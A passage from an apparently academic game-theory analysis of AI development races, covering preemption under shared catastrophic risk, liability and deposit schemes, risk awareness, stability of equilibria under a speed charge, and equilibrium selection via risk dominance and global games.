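A larger disaster doesn't necessarily make developers more careful, even if they would suffer from it themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, demonstrates this with a model first circulated in December 2025. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. With probability π the AGI is aligned and has a value of V, of which the follower receives a share φ. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe. D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, expressed in money, and I is the cost of deployment. The expected payoffs are

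leader: (1 − φ)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: φπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two payoffs. The player therefore wants to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2φ)π), however large D is. Similarly, the damage from the rival's speed does not affect best replies in the speed game.

For example, if the winner takes everything (φ = 0) and π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, the model has three thresholds.

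| Value of V at which | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is as good as following | I/π | 12.5 |
| The leader breaks even | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 37.5 |
| The two players together break even | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 62.5 |

If V is between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger D raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

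Private liability raises the threshold for deployment because only the leader pays it, so the loss no longer cancels. If the leader owes an additional Z in a catastrophe, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)Z)/π. With Z = 2D, this is 62.5, the third threshold in the table. The leader's liability then equals the total harm to both players, so neither deploys unless the expected gain covers the expected harm to both.

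Whether this removes the suicide region depends on whose expected value one measures. A liability of D already raises the deployment threshold to 37.5, the leader's original break-even point, which closes the region as Tan first defines it. A liability of 2D is necessary to prevent deployment that makes the two players worse off together. But even then, a leader at the new threshold has a negative expected payoff once the liability is included, because a prize of 50 minus a cost of 10 and an expected loss of 60 leaves it at −20. It deploys because following would also leave it at −20. The liability payment is a transfer, so it doesn't count as a loss to society.

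Tan proposes that developers deposit the money before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if its AGI is misaligned. The proposal in the text is stricter, because a developer that deploys without independent safety certification loses the deposit even if nothing goes wrong. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller than one paid only in a catastrophe. In the example, a certain loss of 40 raises the threshold to 62.5, compared with a catastrophe liability of 200.

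Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and suggests the rule as a target for severe but survivable disasters. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, and so would sharing the prize, perhaps through an agreement that gives the follower part of the profits. In the example, a follower's share of 40 per cent has the same effect as a liability of 200, and a share of 20 per cent halves the liability needed.

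The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys with the same probability of catastrophe. If the rival would also wait, or would use the time to make its AGI safer, waiting would reduce the expected loss and D would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race, has a stable cooperative equilibrium when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The suicide region therefore describes developers who already expect their rival to deploy. It gives no reason to think that a slower industry would start racing because the danger had increased.

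### When awareness of risk slows a developer

News of danger can change a developer's choices without any change in the law. Suppose a developer believes that the probability of disaster is a·h(s_i, s_j), where a measures its awareness of risk, and that a disaster would cost it K. Its expected loss is then aK·h(s_i, s_j), and greater awareness changes its return to speed at the rate

−K·∂h/∂s_i.

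Awareness therefore slows the developer only if it believes its own speed adds to the danger. If it expects the same danger whatever it does, awareness worsens its prospects but doesn't change its choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han build this link between conduct and danger into their experiment, where a player's own Unsafe choices increase its chance of a setback. The link is weaker in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the danger depends on how far the leading developer is ahead of safety. A trailing developer adds nothing to this danger until it overtakes the leader, so awareness of the danger gives it no direct reason to slow down while catching up.

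Slower development can increase the danger by prolonging exposure to it. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month. At the racing pace in Gan's baseline, a month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.108 because labs learn more about safety, but increases it by 0.026 because they spend longer at each level of capability. The net reduction is about 0.083. In a takeoff that lasts 9 months instead of 18, the figures are 0.110 and 0.064, so delay helps much less. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would increase the hazard at every pace, and a lab that took the danger more seriously would speed up.

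When delay does reduce the hazard, awareness can have a large effect. If all the racing labs in Gan's model came to believe that every hazard was twice as large, the hazard reduction they require to delay another month would fall from 0.083 to 0.041, measured on the original estimate. In Gan's calculations, labs cut their research from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power when the required reduction is 0.045. Because 0.041 is lower still, doubling the perceived hazard should slow them at least as much, provided the same condition still identifies the equilibrium. If the original estimate was right, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to below 49 per cent.

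Awareness has a different effect on a developer that considers itself safer than its rivals. In Tan's model, such a developer gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) from leading, because it prevents a less careful rival from deploying first. Suppose it puts its own chance of an aligned AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With D = 50 and the other numbers as before, it will deploy once V exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5. With D = 100, it would deploy even if V were zero. If every developer believes it is the safest, learning that a catastrophe could be worse encourages all of them to hurry. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning.

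News about the likelihood of a catastrophe may affect the race differently from news about its size. Tan argues that a warning shot (a limited disaster that reveals the danger) would not slow the race unless it led to liability or prize sharing, because D cancels out. But a disaster might also convince both players that AGI is less likely to be aligned. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the original deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, since the winner is less likely to get a useful system. Players would then hold back an AGI worth 15, which they would previously have deployed.

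Evidence of danger is often evidence of capability too. A model that breaks into other companies' systems during a test is alarming, but it also suggests that the next model could be very valuable. Suppose such news doubles the prize for commercial leadership without changing the value of the rest of each lab's business. By Gan's formula, the hazard reduction that labs require for another month of delay then rises from 0.083 to about 0.108. Labs therefore speed up unless the news raises their estimate of the hazard by at least about 30 per cent, and they slow down if the increase is larger than that.

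If the news raised the value of every surviving lab in the same proportion as the prize, labs would also have more to lose, and only the effect of the hazard would remain. Whether frightening demonstrations slow the race therefore depends partly on whether developers expect the benefits to go to one winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar concern that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

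### Awareness in one developer or in all

If a developer's own speed adds to the danger, its awareness of the risk acts like the one-sided charge in the speed game. The developer slows down, and its rival slows a little in response. The rival reacts only to the change in speed, so it doesn't have to share the developer's fears or even know about them.

With only two actions, raising one developer's risk awareness may change nothing. Suppose both developers in the Safe/Unsafe game put the maximum setback risk at 0.4. Unsafe is then the best reply to either action, so both choose it. If one developer raises its estimate to 0.6, it prefers Safe only if its rival also chooses Safe. The rival still chooses Unsafe, so both remain Unsafe. If both raise their estimates to 0.6, Safe development by both also becomes an equilibrium, which changes the slowest equilibrium but leaves the fastest at Unsafe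 development by both.

Greater alarm in one developer can make up for less in the other. A developer that puts the risk at 0.95 chooses Safe whatever its rival does. If the rival can rely on this, Safe is its best reply as long as it puts the risk above 0.515. If its estimate is 0.6, the only equilibrium is for both to be Safe. If its estimate is still 0.4, it races anyway, and the alarmed developer loses the race and earns 5.4 points.

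In Gan's race, one alarmed lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than three do. If fear of a catastrophe led one lab to cut research from 50 to 10 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 per cent after its rivals had adjusted. If all three labs made the same cut, it would fall to 52 per cent. With a cut to 5 per cent, the probability would be 65 per cent if one lab made it and 40 per cent if all three did. When only one lab cuts its research, most of the remaining danger comes from its rivals, whose own estimates of the risk have not changed.

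## What the theorem does not say when there are several equilibria

Theorem 6 gives the direction in which a policy moves the fastest and slowest equilibria. It does not cover the equilibria between them or show which equilibrium developers will be in after the policy change. It also allows for a policy that moves neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium, and for one that makes the fastest vanish. All of this can happen in both the speed game and the Safe/Unsafe game.

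### Equilibria in between can move the wrong way

In the speed game, a charge of 0.02 lowers the slowest and fastest equilibria but raises the middle one from 0.5 to 0.611. The three equilibrium speeds solve a cubic equation and always add up to 1.5, so the rise in the middle speed equals the combined fall in the other two.

The charge raises the middle equilibrium because developers react strongly to each other near it. At a speed of 0.5, a developer's best reply rises by 1.2 units for each unit its rival adds. With the charge, a developer whose rival's speed is 0.5 would choose a speed below 0.5. If both developers slowed by 0.1, the best reply would fall by about 0.12, so each would want to slow further. If both sped up by 0.1, the best reply would rise by about 0.12, and the extra 0.02 would roughly offset the charge. Vives's multiplier, 1/(1 − r′), gives a similar answer. With a slope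 r′ of 1.2, the multiplier is −5, which predicts that a charge of 0.02 raises the middle equilibrium by 0.10.

Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, warns students about this limit of the theorem with a model of people searching for trading partners. Each person chooses an effort a at a cost of a²/2 and finds a partner with probability a·g(ā), where ā is the average effort of the others. If a match is worth θ, the best reply is θg(ā). The example has three equilibria. When matches become more valuable, effort rises in the largest equilibrium and falls in the middle one. It stays at zero in the smallest, because nobody can find a partner if nobody else is looking.

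The Safe/Unsafe game has a mixed equilibrium between its two pure ones. If the rival chooses Unsafe with probability q, a developer's expected gain from choosing Unsafe is 62.6 − 121.6p + 53.6pq. The developer is willing to randomise only if this is zero, so

q = (121.6p − 62.6)/(53.6p).

In the mixed equilibrium, the probability that a developer chooses Unsafe rises from 0.32 to 0.81 when the maximum risk p rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A higher risk makes Unsafe less attractive, so developers remain indifferent only if something offsets it. The offset comes from a rival that is more likely to choose Unsafe, which leaves them less to lose in a setback.

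More encouragingly, the formula also implies that a developer prefers Unsafe only if it thinks its rival will choose Unsafe with a probability above q. When p is 0.6, a one-in-three chance is enough to make it race, but when p is 0.8 it has to be more than 80 per cent sure.

### Developers can switch equilibria

A switch from the slow equilibrium to the fast one can still outweigh the effect of a policy. With the charge of 0.02, such a switch would raise developers' speed from 0.146 to 0.785, and an observer who saw only these two speeds would probably conclude that the charge had made developers go faster.

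The bounds on rationalizable speeds do not rule out the switch, because every speed from 0.146 to 0.785 is rationalizable both with and without the charge.

Complementarity alone excludes very little when a game has several equilibria. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) proves that any game with at least two pure equilibria has strategic complements under some order of the players' actions. He puts one equilibrium at the bottom and another at the top, and leaves all other combinations of actions unranked against each other. Best replies never fall under this order, but every combination lies between the two equilibria, so using them as bounds excludes nothing.

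Echenique shows that some games with several equilibria respond to a parameter in ways that no order of the actions can explain as complementarity. His own way of ordering actions, which puts one equilibrium at the bottom, would also fail in the speed game, because a charge moves the equilibria and the combination at the bottom would no longer be a best reply to itself. The theorem is still useful for predicting the effects of policy on an AI race because speeds have a natural order that stays the same under every policy, and a charge makes higher speeds less profitable for everyone.

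### The bounds may not move at all

In the Safe/Unsafe game, both pure equilibria exist whenever the maximum risk p is between about 0.515 and 0.921. If p rises from 0.55 to 0.90, both developers are still Unsafe in the fastest equilibrium and Safe in the slowest.

| Maximum risk p | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from Unsafe against a Safe rival | −4.3 | −46.8 | −52.9 |
| Gain from Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 25.2 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
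| Probability of Unsafe in the mixed equilibrium | 0.15 | 0.97 | none |
| Each developer's payoff if both are Unsafe | 30.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

When p rises to 0.90, two racing developers lose more than three quarters of their expected payoff, yet neither has a reason to change its choice. The pure equilibria stay the same, so looking only at them would miss that the extra risk has almost eliminated the incentive to race. The gain from choosing Unsafe against an Unsafe rival falls from 25.2 to 1.4 points. If p rises to 0.95, this gain becomes negative and the Unsafe equilibrium disappears.

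The bounds do not change here because developers have only two choices, much as small charges had no effect in the speed game with steps of 0.1.

### A slightly larger charge can have a much larger effect

In the speed game, the middle and fastest equilibria approach each other as the charge increases, and eventually both vanish.

| Charge t | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.146 | 0.500 | 0.854 |
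| 0.01 | 0.124 | 0.551 | 0.825 |
| 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.611 | 0.785 |
| 0.027 | 0.092 | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| 0.028 | 0.090 | none | none |

The two equilibria meet at a speed of 0.704, where the slope of the best reply, 4.8s(1 − s), equals 1. Substituting that speed into the equilibrium condition gives a charge of t ≈ 0.0272. At any higher charge, the only equilibrium is the slow one, with a speed near 0.092, so it is both the slowest and the fastest. Raising the charge from 0 to 0.027 lowers the fastest equilibrium speed by 0.135, and raising it by another 0.001 lowers that speed by about 0.63.

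Theorem 6 does not distinguish between the two reductions, because the fastest equilibrium does not rise in either case. The multiplier gives some warning, since at the fastest equilibrium it increases from 2.5 without a charge to about 5 with a charge of 0.02 and more than 30 with a charge of 0.027. An analyst who measured it early on and assumed it would stay the same would greatly underestimate the effect of a larger charge.

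Actual speed may fall much more gradually than the equilibrium. Suppose the government sets the charge at 0.028 when both developers' speed is 0.854, and each then repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's last speed. They take about 100 rounds to fall below 0.4, and about 70 of those rounds are spent between 0.75 and 0.66, where the best reply to any speed is only slightly slower than that speed. Someone evaluating the policy after 50 rounds would find both developers at about 0.70 and barely slowing, and might conclude that the policy had already had its full effect.

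### How developers would adjust from an old equilibrium

The switch from slow to fast looks less likely when we consider how developers would adjust to a charge. Vives and Vravosinos state a result on best replies which implies that a charge cannot make developers faster if they start from an equilibrium from before the charge and keep making best replies to one another's speeds.

Let x* be any list of equilibrium speeds before the charge. B₀(x) lists the developers' best replies to the speeds x without the charge, and B_t(x) lists them with it. The charge lowers the return to speed, so B_t(x) ≤ B₀(x) for every x. In the first round after the charge, developers reply to the old speeds and choose

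x¹ = B_t(x*) ≤ B₀(x*) = x*.

No developer speeds up. In the second round, each faces rivals that are no faster than before. Best replies never fall when rivals speed up, so

x² = B_t(x¹) ≤ B_t(x*) = x¹.

The same step applies in every later round, so speeds never rise. Like the sequence that starts from the top speed, they converge to an equilibrium. This one is an equilibrium of the game with the charge, and no developer is faster in it than in x*.

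With a charge of 0.02, the speed game gives the following paths.

| Old equilibrium | Next three rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | 0.126, 0.115, 0.109 | 0.104 |
| 0.500 | 0.480, 0.456, 0.427 | 0.104 |
| 0.854 | 0.834, 0.821, 0.812 | 0.785 |

Developers who start slow therefore end at 0.104 rather than 0.785. Those who start at 0.5 also slow down to 0.104, even though the equilibrium that was at 0.5 has moved up to 0.611.

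The developers do not follow the middle equilibrium because it is unstable. Near 0.5, the slope of the best reply is 1.2, so if both developers are slightly too fast or too slow, the error grows by about a fifth each round and doubles in about four rounds. At the slowest and fastest equilibria the slope is 0.6, so an error shrinks by about 40 per cent each round. A charge lowers an equilibrium where the slope r′ is below 1, because the multiplier 1/(1 − r′) is positive, and raises it where the slope is above 1, because the multiplier is negative. In the speed game, the equilibria that move the wrong way are therefore exactly the unstable ones.

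Economists call this connection between stability and comparative statics the correspondence principle and trace it to Paul Samuelson's work in 1947. Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, extended it to games with strategic complements. As Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) describe his result in *Iterative Monotone Comparative Statics*, the parameter varies over a convex set, such as all charges between two values, and a rule picks one equilibrium for each value. If the picked equilibrium changes continuously with the parameter, it rises with the parameter if and only if the rule picks stable equilibria.

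A charge reverses the direction, so a continuous selection of stable equilibria falls as the charge increases. The slowest and fastest equilibria in the speed game behave this way for charges up to 0.0272. No continuous selection can follow the fastest equilibrium beyond that point. A rule that switched from the slow equilibrium to the fast one at some charge would not be continuous either, so this result alone does not rule it out.

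Echenique's other result concerns adjustment and allows players to have several best replies. It requires the players' actions to form a complete lattice and their best replies to be upper hemicontinuous, so that the limit of a sequence of best replies is itself a best reply. Best replies must also be strongly increasing, meaning that when rivals raise their actions, a player's lowest new best reply is at least as high as its highest old one. If players start from actions no higher than their lowest best replies, repeated best replies then lead to an equilibrium at least as high as the starting point. A charge makes the old speeds at least as high as the new best replies, so the order reverses and play moves down. The speed game meets these conditions because each developer always has one best reply, which varies continuously and never falls when its rival speeds up.

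Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, shows that some responses in the wrong direction can occur only if the analyst picks unstable equilibria. Kwong (2014), in *A correspondence principle for cooperative differential equations*, proves a version in continuous time, where players adjust gradually rather than in rounds. In this version, locally stable equilibria move in the expected direction, and play moves steadily towards a single limit after a parameter change.

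The mixed equilibrium of the Safe/Unsafe game is unstable for a similar reason. Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove that mixed equilibria are unstable in games with strict complementarities. They assume that players choose the best action given their current beliefs, and that seeing a rival choose a higher action makes them expect higher actions in future. Suppose p is 0.6 and each developer believes its rival will choose Unsafe with probability slightly above 0.32. Both choose Unsafe, each sees the other do so, and both become more certain that Unsafe is the better choice. If they had started slightly below 0.32, the same process would have led both to Safe.

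### Learning that looks further back

Real developers would probably not assume that rivals will repeat their last move. Milgrom and Roberts object that this assumption is arbitrary and makes players look foolish, because their forecast errors can follow a regular pattern that they never notice. Their Theorem 8 therefore covers a much larger class of behaviour, which they call adaptive dynamics.

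Their condition, A6, is that for every date T, players eventually choose only actions they can justify by what their rivals have done since T, or actions that lie between justifiable ones. A player can justify an action if no other action would have done better against every combination of actions within the range its rivals have played since T. In the speed game without a charge, for example, a developer whose rival has kept to speeds between 0.3 and 0.7 since T can justify any speed from 0.273 to 0.727. The condition allows players to reply to the last round, to reply to the average of all past rounds, or to use Bayesian learning, in which they update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Players need not all learn in the same way.

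By Theorem 8, if players play a supermodular game in this way, then for every k there is a date after which all play lies between the k-th terms of the two best-reply sequences that start from the highest and lowest actions. The proof is by induction on k. If play has stayed between the (k − 1)-th terms since some date, players eventually choose only actions they can justify against that range. By the inequality used to eliminate dominated actions, those actions lie between the k-th terms.

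Play therefore ends up in the range between the smallest and largest equilibria, or arbitrarily close to it. With a charge of 0.02, speeds that start anywhere from 0 to 1 eventually approach the range from 0.104 to 0.785. If players have a finite number of actions, play eventually enters the range and stays there. Players who occasionally experiment violate A6, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that in one well-known model of such learning, the bounds still hold on dates when nobody experiments.

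Theorem 8 does not rule out a switch from slow to fast, because it gives the same bounds for every starting point. *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique 2000) shows that learning theory cannot narrow bounds of this kind in general. Developers can stay in whichever of the two equilibria they start in, so any bounds that hold for all starting points must include both.

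Bounds that depend on the starting point can be much tighter. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) derives such bounds for repeated best replies. In its example, two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1. A partner's payoff is the smaller of the two efforts minus the cost of its own, which is less than 1 per unit, so its best reply is to match the other's effort. Any pair of equal efforts is therefore an equilibrium, so Theorem 8 excludes nothing. But if the partners start at 0.3 and 0.4, they swap efforts every round and stay within that range, as Olszewski's bounds imply. These bounds require the lowest and highest best replies to be continuous as well as non-decreasing.

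Balbus and colleagues extend this approach to players who look back over a fixed number of rounds, and apply it to changes in a parameter. Each new action must lie between the lowest best reply to the lowest recent actions and the highest best reply to the highest recent ones. The earlier argument about a charge still applies. If no developer has exceeded its old equilibrium speed, no best reply under the charge can exceed it, so developers who start from the old equilibrium never go faster than they did there.

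Their method can also give an answer when comparing equilibria does not. Suppose the two partners both make an effort of 0.4 and produce a total output of 0.8, and then the first partner's effort becomes twice as productive. In the new equilibria, the first partner works half as hard as the second, but the second partner's effort can be anything from 0 to 1, so output can be lower or higher than before. But if the partners start from their old efforts and adapt to each other, any new equilibrium they reach has an output between 0.8 and 1.6, so output does not fall even though the more productive partner needs less effort to match the other.

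### When a policy changes what developers expect

All of these results about adjustment from an old equilibrium assume that developers first respond to what their rivals have been doing. This assumption can fail if a policy gives developers a new reason to expect their rivals to behave differently. For example, a government might justify a charge by publishing evidence that a major breakthrough is close, and each developer might conclude that the other is about to race.

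Whether this causes a switch depends on how fast each developer expects the other to go. With the charge of 0.02, the middle equilibrium of 0.611 is the dividing line. If two slow developers each come to expect a speed of 0.65 from the other, both choose 0.655 and then continue up to 0.785. If each expects 0.6, both choose 0.598 and then slow down to 0.104. The charge raises the dividing line from 0.5 to 0.611, which makes it harder for fear of a rival to start a race, even though the rise of the middle equilibrium looked like a perverse effect of the policy.

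Advance notice could cause the same problem. If the government announces the charge long before it takes effect, developers may rush to do as much as possible before they have to pay for speed. If both are going faster than 0.611 when the charge begins, their responses to each other will take them to 0.785, which is much faster than they were going before the announcement.

The effect can also last if only one developer changes its expectations. Suppose both are at 0.146 when the charge takes effect, and only developer i expects its rival to go at 0.7. Developer i chooses 0.707, while developer j still expects 0.146 and chooses 0.126. In the next round, i responds to j's low speed by slowing to 0.115, and j responds to i's high speed by accelerating to 0.714. If they keep responding to each other's last speed, they approach a cycle in which one goes at 0.785 and the other at 0.104, swapping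 speeds each round. Their average speed is about 0.44, three times what it was before the charge. Real developers would probably notice the pattern, but the theory does not determine which speed they would settle on.

Milgrom and Roberts think learning models best suit stable institutions, where the behaviour of past participants is a good guide to that of new ones. When a game has no precedent, players have to predict what others will do from the rules and from what they know about people in general, and there is little reason to expect those predictions to be correct. The first charge on the speed of AI development would have few precedents. The developers have watched one another for years, but not under such a charge, so they would have to combine experience with guesswork.

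New expectations can also make a policy more effective. Developers in the fast equilibrium would slow only from 0.854 to 0.785 if they responded to the charge alone. If announcing the charge also convinced each developer that the other would slow to 0.6, both would choose 0.598 and then keep slowing until they reached 0.104.

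## Which equilibrium is better and which one is played

A switch between equilibria can have a larger effect than the policy that accompanies it, so it matters which equilibrium developers would choose if they could. In the speed game, they agree that the slowest equilibrium is best. They may still end up in the fastest, because each has to guess what the other will do and does badly if it guesses wrong.

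### When every developer prefers the slow equilibrium

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7 ranks two equilibria of a supermodular game by what each player earns, when every player's action is at least as high in one equilibrium (the higher) as in the other (the lower). If a player at its highest possible action earns less when its rivals raise theirs, it earns no more in the higher equilibrium than in the lower one. If a player at its lowest possible action earns more when its rivals raise theirs, it earns at least as much in the higher equilibrium as in the lower one.

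Milgrom and Roberts call the proof obvious and leave it out. For a player that its rivals' actions harm, it takes three lines, with x̄_n as the player's highest action:

f_n(y_n, y_−n) − f_n(y_n, z_−n) ≤ f_n(x̄_n, y_−n) − f_n(x̄_n, z_−n) ≤ 0,

f_n(y_n, z_−n) ≤ f_n(z_n, z_−n),

and therefore f_n(y) ≤ f_n(z).

The first line follows from A4 and the assumption about the highest action. Under A4, the gain from moving up from y_n to x̄_n does not shrink when rivals raise their actions, so if those increases harm the player even at x̄_n, they harm it at least as much at y_n. The second line holds because z_n is a best reply to z_−n.

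In the speed game, the payoff of a developer at full speed changes with its rival's speed, s_j, at the rate 4.8s_j(1 − s_j) − 1.2. This rate is zero when s_j is 0.5 and negative at every other speed, so the theorem's condition holds, though only just. At an equilibrium speed s, a developer's payoff simplifies to s²/2 − 1.2s.

| Equilibrium | Speed | Gain from own speed | Damage from rival's speed | Payoff |
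|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0.146 | 0.011 | 0.176 | −0.165 |
| Middle | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.600 | −0.475 |
| Fastest | 0.854 | 0.364 | 1.024 | −0.660 |

A developer earns much more from its own speed in the fastest equilibrium, but the damage from its rival's speed grows by more, so both developers prefer the slowest equilibrium. This ranking depends on the damage per unit of the rival's speed, which is 1.2 here. If it were below 0.5, both developers would prefer the fastest equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1.2, they would still prefer the slowest, but the theorem's condition would fail and an analyst would have to compare the payoffs directly. The damage doesn't affect best replies, so nobody can estimate it by watching how developers respond to one another.

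Even the slowest equilibrium is faster than the developers would like. Each would have a payoff of zero if both stood still, but neither will do so alone, because a little speed raises its payoff whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore gain from a charge that applies to both. With a charge of 0.02, the payoff rises from −0.165 to −0.120 in the slowest equilibrium and from −0.660 to −0.634 in the fastest. These payoffs are net of the charge, so developers gain even if the government keeps the money. An AI company that asks for binding industry-wide rules may thus be acting in its own interest, even if it would not slow down alone.

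The condition also holds in the Safe/Unsafe game, where an Unsafe developer always earns less against an Unsafe rival than against a Safe one. Whenever both outcomes are equilibria, both developers prefer the Safe one. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones once the maximum risk p exceeds about 0.132. Between 0.132 and 0.515 the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance about the rival's intentions cannot help them, but it can help above 0.515.

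Players do not always agree on which equilibrium is better. Milgrom and Roberts point out that if higher actions benefit some players and harm others, the best equilibrium for one group is the worst for the other. In their example, two firms compete in output, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it produces most and its competitor least. Two AI developers whose speeds are strict substitutes would have the same conflict if each were harmed by the other's speed. Unlike the developers in the speed game, they could not both want to move to the same equilibrium.

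The theorem also ranks equilibria only for the players. In Milgrom and Roberts's example of price competition, every firm prefers the equilibrium with the highest prices, and customers presumably prefer the one with the lowest. The public in an AI race would share the losses from a disaster but not the profits, so it has a reason to want a slower race than the developers do. However, a slower race would also make the public wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics of government intervention who worry that it would mainly protect the profits of established companies, and agreement among developers that slower is better does not show that these critics are wrong.

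### When the better equilibrium is the riskier bet

A developer that prefers both sides to be Safe may still choose Unsafe, because being Safe against an Unsafe rival means losing the race. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a way to compare equilibria when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a rival that is equally likely to take either action.

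In the Safe/Unsafe game, the expected gain from choosing Unsafe against such a rival is

62.6 − 94.8p,

which is zero at p ≈ 0.66. Unsafe is risk-dominant below that level and Safe above it. The same value of p makes the probability of Unsafe in the mixed equilibrium exactly one half.

When p is 0.6, a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe expects 37.9 points from Unsafe and 32.2 from Safe. Yet both developers would do better if both chose Safe, getting 59 points each instead of the 27.2 they would get if both chose Unsafe. When p is 0.9, Unsafe yields only 9.5 points on average against the same rival, so Safe is the better choice for that developer as well as the better equilibrium.

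If developers tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, a policy can change the outcome without removing either equilibrium. Suppose p is 0.6 and the government fines a developer 6 points for choosing Unsafe. Both outcomes are still equilibria, but Safe is now risk-dominant, because the fine exceeds the average gain of 5.7 points from choosing Unsafe.

If each developer in the speed game could choose only the two stable equilibrium speeds, 0.146 and 0.854, it would lose the same 0.25 by mismatching its rival in either direction, so neither speed would be risk-dominant. This tie comes from the symmetry of the chosen coefficients. Any charge, however small, would make the slow speed risk-dominant. If the base return to speed were 0.11 instead of 0.10, with the same two speeds to choose from, the charge would have to exceed 0.01 to have that effect.

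### How private doubts can select an equilibrium

Risk dominance is an arbitrary rule unless there is a reason for a developer to treat its rival's choice as a coin toss. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave one for games with two players and two actions. In a global game, players do not know the payoffs exactly, and each receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about them. As the errors in these signals shrink towards zero, only the risk-dominant action survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies.

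Suppose that the developers in the Safe/Unsafe game consider a wide range of values of p equally likely, and that each has a private estimate of p with an error of at most 0.01. A developer whose estimate is well above 0.921 chooses Safe whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is near 0.921 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is higher than its own, and so at least about an even chance that its rival will choose Safe. At p = 0.92 and even odds, its expected payoff from Unsafe is 24.6 points lower than from Safe, so it also chooses Safe. Developers with slightly lower estimates can work this out and choose Safe too, and the same reasoning then applies to still lower estimates.

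A similar chain starts from estimates well below 0.515, where Unsafe is the best reply to either action, and works upwards. The two chains meet at 0.66. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and is indifferent between the two actions. A developer chooses Safe if its estimate is higher than 0.66 and Unsafe if it is lower. If p were known to be 0.7, both outcomes would be equilibria, but if both developers have private estimates close to 0.7, both choose Safe.

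*Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the result to any number of players and actions. As the errors shrink to zero, only one combination of strategies survives, but which one can depend on how the errors are distributed. The paper gives further conditions on payoffs under which it does not. To predict the outcome of a race with many speeds using a global game, an analyst would therefore need either payoffs that meet those conditions or a good description of the developers' uncertainty.

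The method also requires extreme values of p to be possible. If developers were sure that p could not exceed 0.9, no estimate would make Safe the best choice whatever the rival did, and the chain of reasoning from above would not start. Each developer must also be able to follow the chain through many steps and believe that the other can too.

The information must also stay mostly private. Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that several equilibria can return when public information is accurate enough compared with private information, because players can then coordinate on what everyone has seen. AI developers have their own private test results and views of the danger, but they also read the same incident reports. Publishing evidence could therefore change every developer's estimate of the risk and also help them all settle on the same outcome, whether fast or slow.

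### Fudenberg and Koh's race over time

These selection arguments concern developers who choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh instead study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and ask when firms that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. Each firm's speed is between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

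There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises with the distance. This is a danger of having a capability, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0,

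where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises the profits of both. Development costs nothing directly, so only the danger can make a firm slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. In the racing strategy, a firm always goes at speed 1. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses to wait for the other firm, race a little further before waiting, or race forever. When the firms are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause, and if they are too far above it, they race.

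Which strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. With a discount rate r and starting profits of 1, two firms that are level at the threshold each get

1/(r − g(α − β)) from pacing,

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) from racing.

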